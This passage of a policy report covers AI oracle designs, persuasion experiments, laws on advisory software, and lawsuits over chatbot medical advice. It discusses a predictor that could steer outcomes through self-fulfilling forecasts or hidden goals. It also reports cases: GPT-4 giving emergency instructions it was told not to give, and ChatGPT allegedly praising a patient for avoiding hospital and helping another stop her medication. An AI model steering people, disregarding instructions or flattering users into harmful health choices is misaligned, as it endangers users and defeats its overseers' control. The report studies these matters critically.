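But this design would not have saved the patients in the illustration. If nobody had read the forecast, the doctors would have treated everyone and 40 of the flagged patients would have survived, so the oracle would have predicted 40%. The hospital's original model made the same prediction, because its training data came from before anyone used it. The harm occurred because doctors withheld treatment from patients with a low chance of survival, instead of considering how much the treatment would improve each patient's chances.

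In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a broader alternative to agents, a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals. They acknowledge that its answers would still affect the world through its users. Several different forecasts might each come true if announced, so the system could shape the future by choosing which one to give. To prevent this, they suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence, and withholding answers that would, for example, sway an election.

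Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop this into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Developers would train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the consequences of its answers. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error and *C* is how much training could increase that share. Both are plausibly small, because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors that training does not reward. But nobody has measured either in a working system, and the paper gives no complete method for preparing the training data.

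The proof covers hidden goals in the predictor, not ordinary errors or deliberate misuse. The hospital's model had no hidden goals, so ruling them out would not have prevented the deaths. The proposed system also includes a safety check that estimates whether releasing an answer would cause harm. This check could have helped only if the data showed what happens to similar patients with and without treatment.

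### How far answers can change beliefs

The concern about oracles depends partly on how much a system can influence people through text alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of persuaders shifted these ratings, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

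| Persuader | Shift towards the position (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13–14 |

The researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in the group's earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that the persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. A system could therefore probably steer people using only true statements, by choosing which ones to include.

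When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This gives some support to another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, an oracle that can give only a limited amount of information. But the limited AI still moved people by almost 10 points, and a patient with a complicated illness may need a long answer.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. In Maier's experiment, talking to a chatbot did not change donations. One possible reason for the difference is that Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told the AI to raise money. Their results show how much a model can influence people when it is asked to persuade them, so they don't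 establish how much influence it has when a user asks for advice.

When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters for an election months away, but it does little to protect a patient who has to decide about treatment the same day.

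## When does the law treat a system as only advisory?

Advice can strongly influence a person's decision, so lawmakers who regulate automated decisions have to settle how much influence a system can have and still count as only advisory. Under some laws, the answer depends on the purpose the maker states, and under others on how much the output affects decisions in practice. In California and New York City, it depends on the procedure an organisation follows, such as whether an employee considers other information before deciding.

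| Law | What it covers | A system escapes the main duties if | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures Act (US, 2016) | Medical software | It supports health professionals who can review the basis for its advice | Maker's intention, and what the product shows its users |
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Significant decisions about individuals | Nobody draws strongly on its output | Actual influence |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) (EU) | Listed uses such as hiring and credit | Its maker intends it for a minor task and it does not profile people | Maker's intention |
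| California privacy rules | Significant decisions by larger businesses | A qualified person reviews the output and other information | The business's procedure |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Consequential decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and insurance | Its output plays a minor part or does not affect the outcome | Actual influence, but intention for chatbots |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | Another factor counts at least as much and the output does not overrule people | The employer's procedure |

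Only the first of these laws applies directly to someone who asks a chatbot about their own symptoms. The other five mostly concern decisions that an organisation makes about somebody else, so they offer little protection to a patient who decides alone to stay at home because a chatbot was reassuring.

### Medical software for professionals

In the United States, software that counts as a medical device comes under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can require evidence that it works before anyone sells it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some advisory software out of that category. To qualify, the software has to meet four criteria:

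1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets those professionals review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

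All four criteria concern what the maker intends the software to do. The third expressly allows recommendations about diagnosis. The exemption depends on who receives the advice and whether that person can check it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the criteria. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but developers use it to decide whether they need the agency's permission.

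The main change is that the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend a particular antibiotic after considering a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer a list of options, because the FDA thought that a specific recommendation directed the doctor's judgement instead of supporting it.

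Law firms disagree about what this means. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says such software may fall outside the device category. Covington says the FDA has kept its interpretation of the Act but chosen not to enforce it, which fits the guidance better. The difference matters to developers because the agency could start enforcing its interpretation without any change in the law. Covington also notes that the FDA does not explain how to tell when only one option is appropriate, so developers have to judge this for their own products.

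The old rule may not have protected patients. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists agreed with GPT-4's wrong answers much more often when it listed five diagnoses than when it gave one. That result was tentative, but it gives no reason to think a list makes doctors more critical.

### Urgent decisions and automation bias

The FDA has stayed strict about urgent decisions. Its guidance gives the example of software that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if the software predicts long-term risk, but the software remains a regulated device if it uses the same information to predict an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, the guidance is more lenient toward software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain than for back pain after an accident, when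 the patient may need immediate treatment.

The FDA reasons that a professional who has to act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Its guidance now discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion, on independent review. The FDA says this bias increases in urgent situations because people can't properly consider other information.

Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern with a single article from 2004. The objection to the evidence is fair, but newer research suggests that software can also mislead doctors when they aren't rushed. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had time to look things up, yet those who received flawed advice did much worse. Lack of time is therefore only one cause of automation bias. The boundary is also vague. Covington notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical",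 and the 24-hour forecast is only an example.

When users have time to review the advice, the fourth criterion depends largely on what the software shows them. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended use, identify the information the program needs, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and flag missing data about the patient. In two of the FDA's examples, a program searches a database of clinical studies and produces a ranked list of approved treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The FDA does not consider the cancer program a device because it gives doctors the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. It considers the depression program a device because that program does neither.

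This gives developers a good reason to make their advice easier to check. But software can meet the criterion if a doctor could review its advice, even if doctors don't. In Dell'Acqua's model, recruiters checked less often as the AI improved. A hospital could buy the cancer program and give its doctors five minutes per patient, and the law would still treat the program as support for independent judgement.

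### How consumer chatbots fit or escape

The exemption covers only advice to health professionals. The FDA states that software that supports or gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and one of its examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. The distinction makes sense because patients usually know less than professionals and are less able to check an answer.

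Read alone, that rule would seem to cover a chatbot that tells someone whether to go to hospital, but software is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. OpenAI's statement that its health features are not intended for diagnosis or treatment therefore supports an argument that the product is not a device, as well as informing users.

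The statement does not settle the matter, because under the FDA's general rules the agency can infer a maker's intention from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale, as well as from the maker's own words. The agency could point out that OpenAI consulted physicians about how urgently ChatGPT should encourage people to seek care. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT answers questions on almost every subject and that helping someone prepare for an appointment is not treatment. Both arguments are reasonable, and the guidance for professional software does not resolve them.

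A program is unlikely to escape regulation as a medical device merely because it doesn't name a disease. The FDA describes two programs that analyse five successive intervals between heartbeats. One diagnoses atrial fibrillation, while the other reports a possible irregularity and recommends follow-up tests. The FDA treats both as devices, partly because each analyses a pattern from a heart monitor and partly because the agency considers even the second program's output a specific diagnostic output or directive.

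A chatbot can also count as a device and still go unregulated in practice. The FDA has long declined to enforce its rules for some low-risk products, including certain symptom checkers that list possible conditions and advise people when to see a doctor. Covington says the January guidance announced no new policy for symptom checkers or health chatbots and did not directly address AI. The FDA planned to revise its separate policy on medical apps during the 2026 fiscal year, which could clarify which symptom checkers it will regulate.

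Weissman's experiment shows why a system's stated purpose is a poor guide to the advice patients receive. GPT-4 gave specific emergency instructions every time, even though the researchers had told it not to. A regulator would find this device-like advice by testing the answers, but not by reading only the maker's description.

A separate Colorado law, the Chatbot Safety Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and forbids anyone to represent a chatbot's output as equivalent to licensed professional services, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It also requires protocols for conversations about suicide and self-harm. The ban on false claims could stop an app from presenting itself as a doctor, but it does little about an app that disclaims that role and then gives the same advice.

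### When a credit score becomes a decision

European data protection law goes furthest in considering how a system is used, rather than just whether it is called advisory. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities state that having an employee approve each result is not enough by itself to avoid this rule. They still consider a decision fully automated if a person routinely applies the output without any real influence on the result.

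The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but kept the details secret. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

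The CJEU rejected this usual defence of an advisory system in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that a "decision" can be any act that significantly affects a person, including calculating a score. SCHUFA produced the score by automated means, and the score had a significant effect because the German court had found that a bank would refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision if lenders drew "strongly" on it.

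The court treated the score as the decision, so it does not help SCHUFA that a bank employee signs the refusal if that employee nearly always follows the score.

The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, OQ could not demand that SCHUFA explain the score's logic. The bank might have to explain its decision, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

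The judgment does not ban credit scores. An automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract, if national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Safeguards include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision. STAT reported that naviHealth's staff were pressed to treat nH Predict's estimates as limits. Under the judgment's reasoning, a program like nH Predict could count as making decisions if it were used that way in Europe.

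Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic blog on constitutional law, stresses that the result rested on a factual finding about how banks used the score. Another score could count as only advisory if lenders gave it less weight. The court did not say how often lenders must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly".

The finding is also weaker evidence of the score's influence than it appears. Banks may refuse nearly everyone with a low score because of the score itself, or because those applicants also have low incomes and unpaid debts that would have led to refusal anyway. The court did not need to distinguish between these explanations. Override rates are hard to interpret for the same reason.

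### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses a different test. It imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, public benefits, health and life insurance, and emergency triage. Article 6(3) exempts a system used in one of these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

This sounds like a test of actual influence, but the conditions that follow concern what the maker intends. The system must be intended for one of four limited roles:

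- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improving work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detecting departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing the human assessment
- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating documents

The maker makes the first judgement and has to document its reasons before putting the system on the market. A regulator can check those reasons without waiting to see how customers use the product.

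An exception limits how much this helps companies. A system on the high-risk list always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, finances, health or behaviour. Most programs that score job applicants or borrowers do this. Calling the score a recommendation doesn't change their high-risk status, even if a person reads every file.

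Under the Cures Act, a professional's ability to review advice can take software out of American device regulation. Article 14 of the AI Act instead gives makers of high-risk systems an additional duty to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations. A separate article requires organisations using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

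Article 14's requirement that people be aware of automation bias is modest. In the European Commission's own experiment, recruiters and bankers knew that a program was biased and still followed it as readily as others followed a fair one. Vicente and Matute's participants also knew that their AI made mistakes. An organisation may satisfy the requirement by training its staff about automation bias, without changing many decisions.

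General-purpose chatbots create a further difficulty because their makers do not intend them for any one task. A hospital that adapts such a chatbot to triage emergency patients changes its intended purpose, and can therefore take on the maker's duties under the Act. This closes part of the gap between stated purpose and real use, but a patient's use of the same chatbot at home does not by itself impose those duties on the patient or the maker.

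None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply to systems on the high-risk list from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines with practical examples of what is and is not high-risk. For now, Article 22 of the GDPR is the more useful protection for someone harmed by a score.

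### How California narrowed its rules

The California privacy agency's November 2024 draft rules covered technology that replaced human decisions or "substantially facilitated" them, for example by producing a score that a reviewer used as a key factor. After businesses objected, the agency removed technology that only facilitated decisions. The final rules, completed in 2025, cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making.

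Even "substantially" means less than it seems to. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that technology substantially replaces a person only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse it together with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis

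Someone who clicks "accept" without opening the file does not meet the second condition. But a reviewer can meet all three conditions and still follow the score every time. The agency does not require a minimum time per case or evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the rules must tell people before using such technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. A business is exempt from these duties for any decision that already has an involved human reviewer. Smaller companies are also exempt, because the rules apply only above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million.

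### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into practice. In May 2026 it replaced that law with a narrower one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that makes, guides or assists decisions about people, so it can apply even when a person makes the decision. It covers a system only if the output "materially influences" the decision, which means the output is more than a "de minimis" (trivial) factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or recommending what to do. An organisation that uses such a system must give notice. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation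 must also explain the system's part in it and offer a chance to correct wrong data.

The person can also request "meaningful human review", for which Colorado sets stricter requirements than California sets for human involvement. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and "not default to the system output". In Colorado, this review is a remedy after a bad outcome and does not exempt organisations from the law. They have to offer it only where that is "commercially reasonable".

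Developers owe information to the organisations that use their systems only if they marketed, configured or sold those systems for consequential decisions. Chatbots fall outside the definition if nobody markets or intends them for such decisions and their use policy prohibits that use. An employer who used a chatbot to rank applicants would probably lose this exclusion, because anyone's intentions count, not only the maker's. OpenAI's policy against automating high-stakes actions "without human review" might not qualify ChatGPT for the exclusion, since it still allows people to use ChatGPT's output in such decisions if somebody reviews it.

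The law will have limited effect in medicine because, according to Holland & Knight (2026), it broadly exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, such as hospitals, except when they use the technology for employment decisions.

Technology companies think the threshold is too low. CCIA (2026), an industry association, contrasts it with California's and asked the state to tighten it. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "de minimis":

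| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is de minimis if | Its effect is trifling or incidental | It is not a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | It can still be a material influence | It may be de minimis if they mattered significantly more |
| Evidence that helps the organisation | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output | The decision-maker reviewed substantial other information and had the authority and knowledge to decide |

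Suppose a landlord gives a tenant-screening score 20% of the weight in a decision and the applicant's income and references 80%. Standard 1 would probably cover the score, because 20% is not trivial, but Standard 2 might not. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, Fisher Phillips expects the choice between these standards to determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools.

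Under both standards, the state presumes that a system materially influenced a decision if the system scored or ranked someone, the decision-maker saw the result, and the decision is consistent with it. The organisation then has to provide evidence that the system did not materially influence the decision.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the department chose Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October. Crenshaw supports that choice but objects to the presumption on the grounds that it confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software triggers the presumption, and this will happen more often as the software becomes more accurate.

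The trial of bail recommendations in Dane County gives this objection some support, because the judge agreed with the software almost as often without seeing its recommendation. Colorado's law does not cover bail, but a presumption like this one would apply whenever the judge saw the recommendation and made a matching decision, even though most of those decisions would have matched anyway.

The organisation can rebut the presumption, though, and it has much better access to the evidence than a rejected applicant. Standard 2 lets it use evidence of knowledge, authority and review of other information, criteria that closely resemble California's test of human involvement. Colorado may therefore end up exempting many of the same systems, but the organisation has to prove its case. EPIC, a privacy group, told the state's October hearing that many of the draft rules would let organisations continue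 to avoid responsibility.

Enforcement may also be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and he or she must adopt final rules by 1 January. The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust, but Crenshaw considers this promise too vague for businesses to rely on.

### What happened in New York City

New York City has the longest experience of letting employers judge whether their software is only advisory. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. Employers who use such a tool must have it independently audited every year for race and sex bias, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

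The city's rules then defined "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. A score meets the definition only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement. The law does not cover an employer who gives the score 33% of the weight and an interview 34%, even if the score decides most close cases.

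Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is breaking the law.

Other evidence suggests that employers exempted themselves. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits and concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. Interviews can't establish how many companies did this or how many were right, but the interviewees had seen how employers and their lawyers interpreted the rules.

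Weak enforcement made the decision easier. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Some of the missing audits may therefore be violations rather than results of the definition. But the definition also makes violations harder to detect, because officials have to find out how much weight recruiters gave the score before they know whether the law applies.

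### One hiring score under five laws

To see the practical differences, suppose a company uses a program that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. The company's written procedure weights the score at 30%, an interview at 40% and the CV at 30%. Trained recruiters see all three and can choose anyone. The last column assumes that recruiters in fact reject nearly everyone with a low score.

| Law | If recruiters follow the procedure | If they nearly always reject low scorers |
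|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably advisory | Probably an automated decision |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk, because it profiles applicants | High-risk |
| California | Outside the rules | Outside, if recruiters still review the other information |
| Colorado, October draft | Presumed covered when the decision matches the score, but the company may rebut this | Presumed covered, and harder to rebut |
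| New York City | Outside the law | Covered if officials can show that the score outweighs the interview |

Only the GDPR clearly gives a different answer when the recruiters' behaviour changes. Under California's rules, the company can keep its exemption by making sure that recruiters open the other documents. The AI Act's result does not depend on how recruiters behave, so the company can't avoid its duties under the Act by adding a reviewer. The Act may also impose duties on a company whose recruiters use the score sensibly.

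### Stated purpose or actual influence?

Tests based on intention are predictable, because a developer can find out before release whether a product needs approval and a regulator can compare the design and documents with the rules. How much a product influences decisions is unknown until customers use it, and it varies among them. One lender might refuse everyone with a low SCHUFA score, while another might invite them to explain their finances. If the law depends on influence, a score's legal status can depend on what other companies do with it.

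An intention test can also improve a product if developers must do more than state their intention. The cancer software in the FDA's example falls outside regulation because doctors can see the studies behind each recommendation. A test based only on influence would give the developer less reason to show the studies, since doctors might read them and still follow the recommendation.

The weakness is that a nominal human reviewer is cheap to add. Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions a year and, as in the earlier example, an employee needs four minutes to accept a recommendation and 20 to check it properly. Accepting them all takes about 670 hours, roughly a third of a full-time job, while checking them all takes about 3,300. If both arrangements qualify for the same exemption, the company has a strong reason to choose the cheaper one, and the people affected by its decisions can't tell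 which one it uses.

California's conditions deny the exemption when human involvement is minimal, but they do not ensure independent judgement. The recruiters and bankers who used the biased program in the European Commission's experiment would probably have met California's standard for human involvement, but their decisions still discriminated against women.

Asking reviewers whether the software influenced them would not solve the problem, because many of Krügel's participants did not notice that ChatGPT had influenced their judgements. The bail trial shows that measuring agreement rates would not solve it either.

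A more direct measure compares decisions made with and without the output. The company in the hiring example could hide the score from recruiters for 200 low-scoring applicants chosen at random. If recruiters rejected 60% of them, compared with 90% of 200 similar applicants whose scores they saw, showing the score would have raised the rejection rate by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points. Recording the recruiter's judgement before the score appears would give similar information about each case. However, Colorado listed this kind of evidence only under the standard it did not choose.

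None of the six laws requires such a comparison. A regulator could still rely on the maker's stated purpose before sale, then ask large users for this evidence once the product was in use. The comparison would be easy to justify for hiring software, because recruiters worked without scores for decades. It would be much harder to justify for software that warns of sepsis, because a patient could die if a correct warning were hidden.

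## Does a disclaimer protect the maker from liability?

Most laws on automated decisions offer little to a patient who acts alone on a chatbot's advice, but a patient who is harmed can still sue. The company will then point to its disclaimer. A disclaimer might make users more careful, and it might also make them responsible for what happens. It can shift responsibility to users even if reading it doesn't change how they behave.

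A disclaimer that reduces the developer's liability can also weaken its incentive to make the software safer. Suppose wrong advice harms 210 people, as in the earlier illustration, and each loses $50,000. The developer could spend $1 million on an improvement that would prevent 60 of these injuries and save users $3 million. If courts make the developer pay half of users' losses, the improvement saves the developer $1.5 million, which is more than it costs. If a disclaimer reduces the developer's share to a tenth, the improvement saves it only $300,000, and a developer that thought only about liability wouldn't make it. Real companies also worry about their reputation, so the effect is probably smaller.

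### What a court has to decide

The details vary by country and type of claim, but courts keep returning to four questions:

- Did the company have a duty to take reasonable care towards this person?
- Was it reasonable to rely on the answer?
- Did a warning reach the user, and did it describe the actual danger?
- Did the advice cause the harm, or did the user's own choice break the chain of causation?

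A disclaimer can help the company with all four. It supports the argument that the company never offered medical advice, that a sensible reader would have checked, and that the user knew the risk and went ahead anyway.

The last argument is weaker than it sounds. Courts generally ask whether the user's choice was foreseeable, and it is very foreseeable that someone who gets advice will follow it. Even a careless user may still recover some of their losses. In California, where most of the lawsuits discussed here are pending, a person who was 40% at fault can usually recover 60%.

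### A radio host and an airline passenger

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by a gun-rights group. It accurately summarised the parts of the text he pasted in, but when he gave it a link instead, it replied that it could not open documents online. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT then wrote that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl already had a copy of the lawsuit and established within an hour and a half that the answer was wrong.

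Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court and lost in May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) summarises Judge Tracie Cason's three grounds for the ruling. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had told him it could not read the link and OpenAI had warned users about errors. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. Third, he admitted that the answer had not damaged him.

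The warnings also helped OpenAI on the negligence claim, as did expert evidence that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Walters argued that releasing a chatbot known to make things up was negligent in itself. Cason rejected this because it would have made OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been. AEI (2025), an American think tank, approves of the ruling because it encourages companies both to warn users and to reduce errors. But Cason had little reason to consider whether warnings work on people who believe what they read, since the only person who read the answer in this case had not believed it.

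Air Canada lost a much smaller case in Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

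In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and is harmed as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the information its chatbot provided. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another.

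| | Walters | Moffatt |
|---|---|---|
| Who read the answer | A journalist | The person who sued |
| Whether the reader believed it | No | Yes |
| What might have alerted the reader | Specific and general warnings | A link to the correct policy |
| Subject of the answer | A lawsuit between other parties | The company's own refund rules |
| Proven loss | None | C$650.88 |
| Result | OpenAI won | Air Canada had to pay |

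The two decisions are compatible. Defamation depends on what a reader would believe, so a warning to Riehl could defeat Walters's claim even though Walters had never seen it. Negligent misrepresentation depends on whether someone reasonably acted on a false statement, and Moffatt had. Air Canada also knew its own refund rules and could easily have made the chatbot state them correctly, whereas OpenAI can't check every answer ChatGPT gives.

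Neither decision settles how far a general disclaimer protects the maker. Riehl received a specific warning that ChatGPT could not read the document, as well as the usual notices. Air Canada also relied on terms in its contract with passengers, but it never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers did not have to decide whether those terms would have protected the airline. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls the ruling a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI.

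A hospital chatbot that gives the wrong instructions for preparing for surgery would resemble Air Canada's chatbot, because the hospital knows its own instructions. The comparison is less clear for ChatGPT's medical answers. Like Moffatt, patients may believe a wrong answer and be harmed by it, but OpenAI has warned them to check, and the answer is not about OpenAI's own services.

### Scott Winters and the recliner

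Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. The following allegations come from his lawyers' complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026).

In October 2024, Winters asked ChatGPT why part of his thigh went numb. It suggested causes, explained when to seek medical attention and recommended that he see a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test in February 2025, it interpreted the result and offered to help with a treatment plan without telling him to see a doctor. The lawyers say such disclaimers disappeared as he used ChatGPT more.

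In June 2025, Winters began having severe dizzy spells. ChatGPT, then using GPT-4o, told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in his recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he should go to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". ChatGPT also told him that tenderness in his groin was not dangerous. Hours later, on 13 July, he was taken to hospital with massive blood clots in both lungs, which he survived.

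The hospital doctors concluded that the clots had developed because he moved too little, which supports his claim that the advice caused the injury. But they also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms. If so, he may already have been ill when ChatGPT advised him to stay in the recliner, and the main harm would be the delay in his diagnosis. OpenAI could also point out that emergency staff examined him on 8 June and thought he was stable, and that people around him urged him to see a doctor. A jury might see his refusal as a free choice or as a sign of how strongly ChatGPT had influenced him.

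Winters argues that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" was not an adequate warning. Experiments by Kıyak and by Spearing support him, because neither detected any effect from that notice. But to win on failure to warn, he also has to show that a better warning would have prevented the injury, and Ibrahim's stronger warnings hardly changed what people intended to do.

Winters's claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly doesn't face this difficulty. He says he repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain that he didn't need a doctor. If it had told him to go to hospital, he wouldn't have needed a warning to distrust its advice.

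### Bowen Wan and the epilepsy medication

Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in California on 27 October 2026. Wan, who lived in Seattle and had severe epilepsy, took 400 milligrams a day of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine. Her parents allege that ChatGPT helped her reduce the dose to zero. They say it designed the schedule and was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports that she died earlier in 2026 of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

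ChatGPT could not change Wan's dose itself, but that limit on its autonomy did not prevent the reduction. A limit on diagnosis would not have helped either, because she already had a diagnosis. Her parents still have to prove that the lower dose caused her death, and EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested this claim. Sudden death can also occur in people who take their medication, although uncontrolled seizures raise the risk.

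A third family sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the death of their son, Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student. His parents allege that ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of the sedative Xanax and the herbal supplement kratom, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care, according to the ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*.

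This response describes the purpose OpenAI intends for its product. But California product liability law also requires makers to consider uses they can reasonably foresee. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, so it would struggle to argue that it could not foresee such use.

### Is bad advice a defective product?

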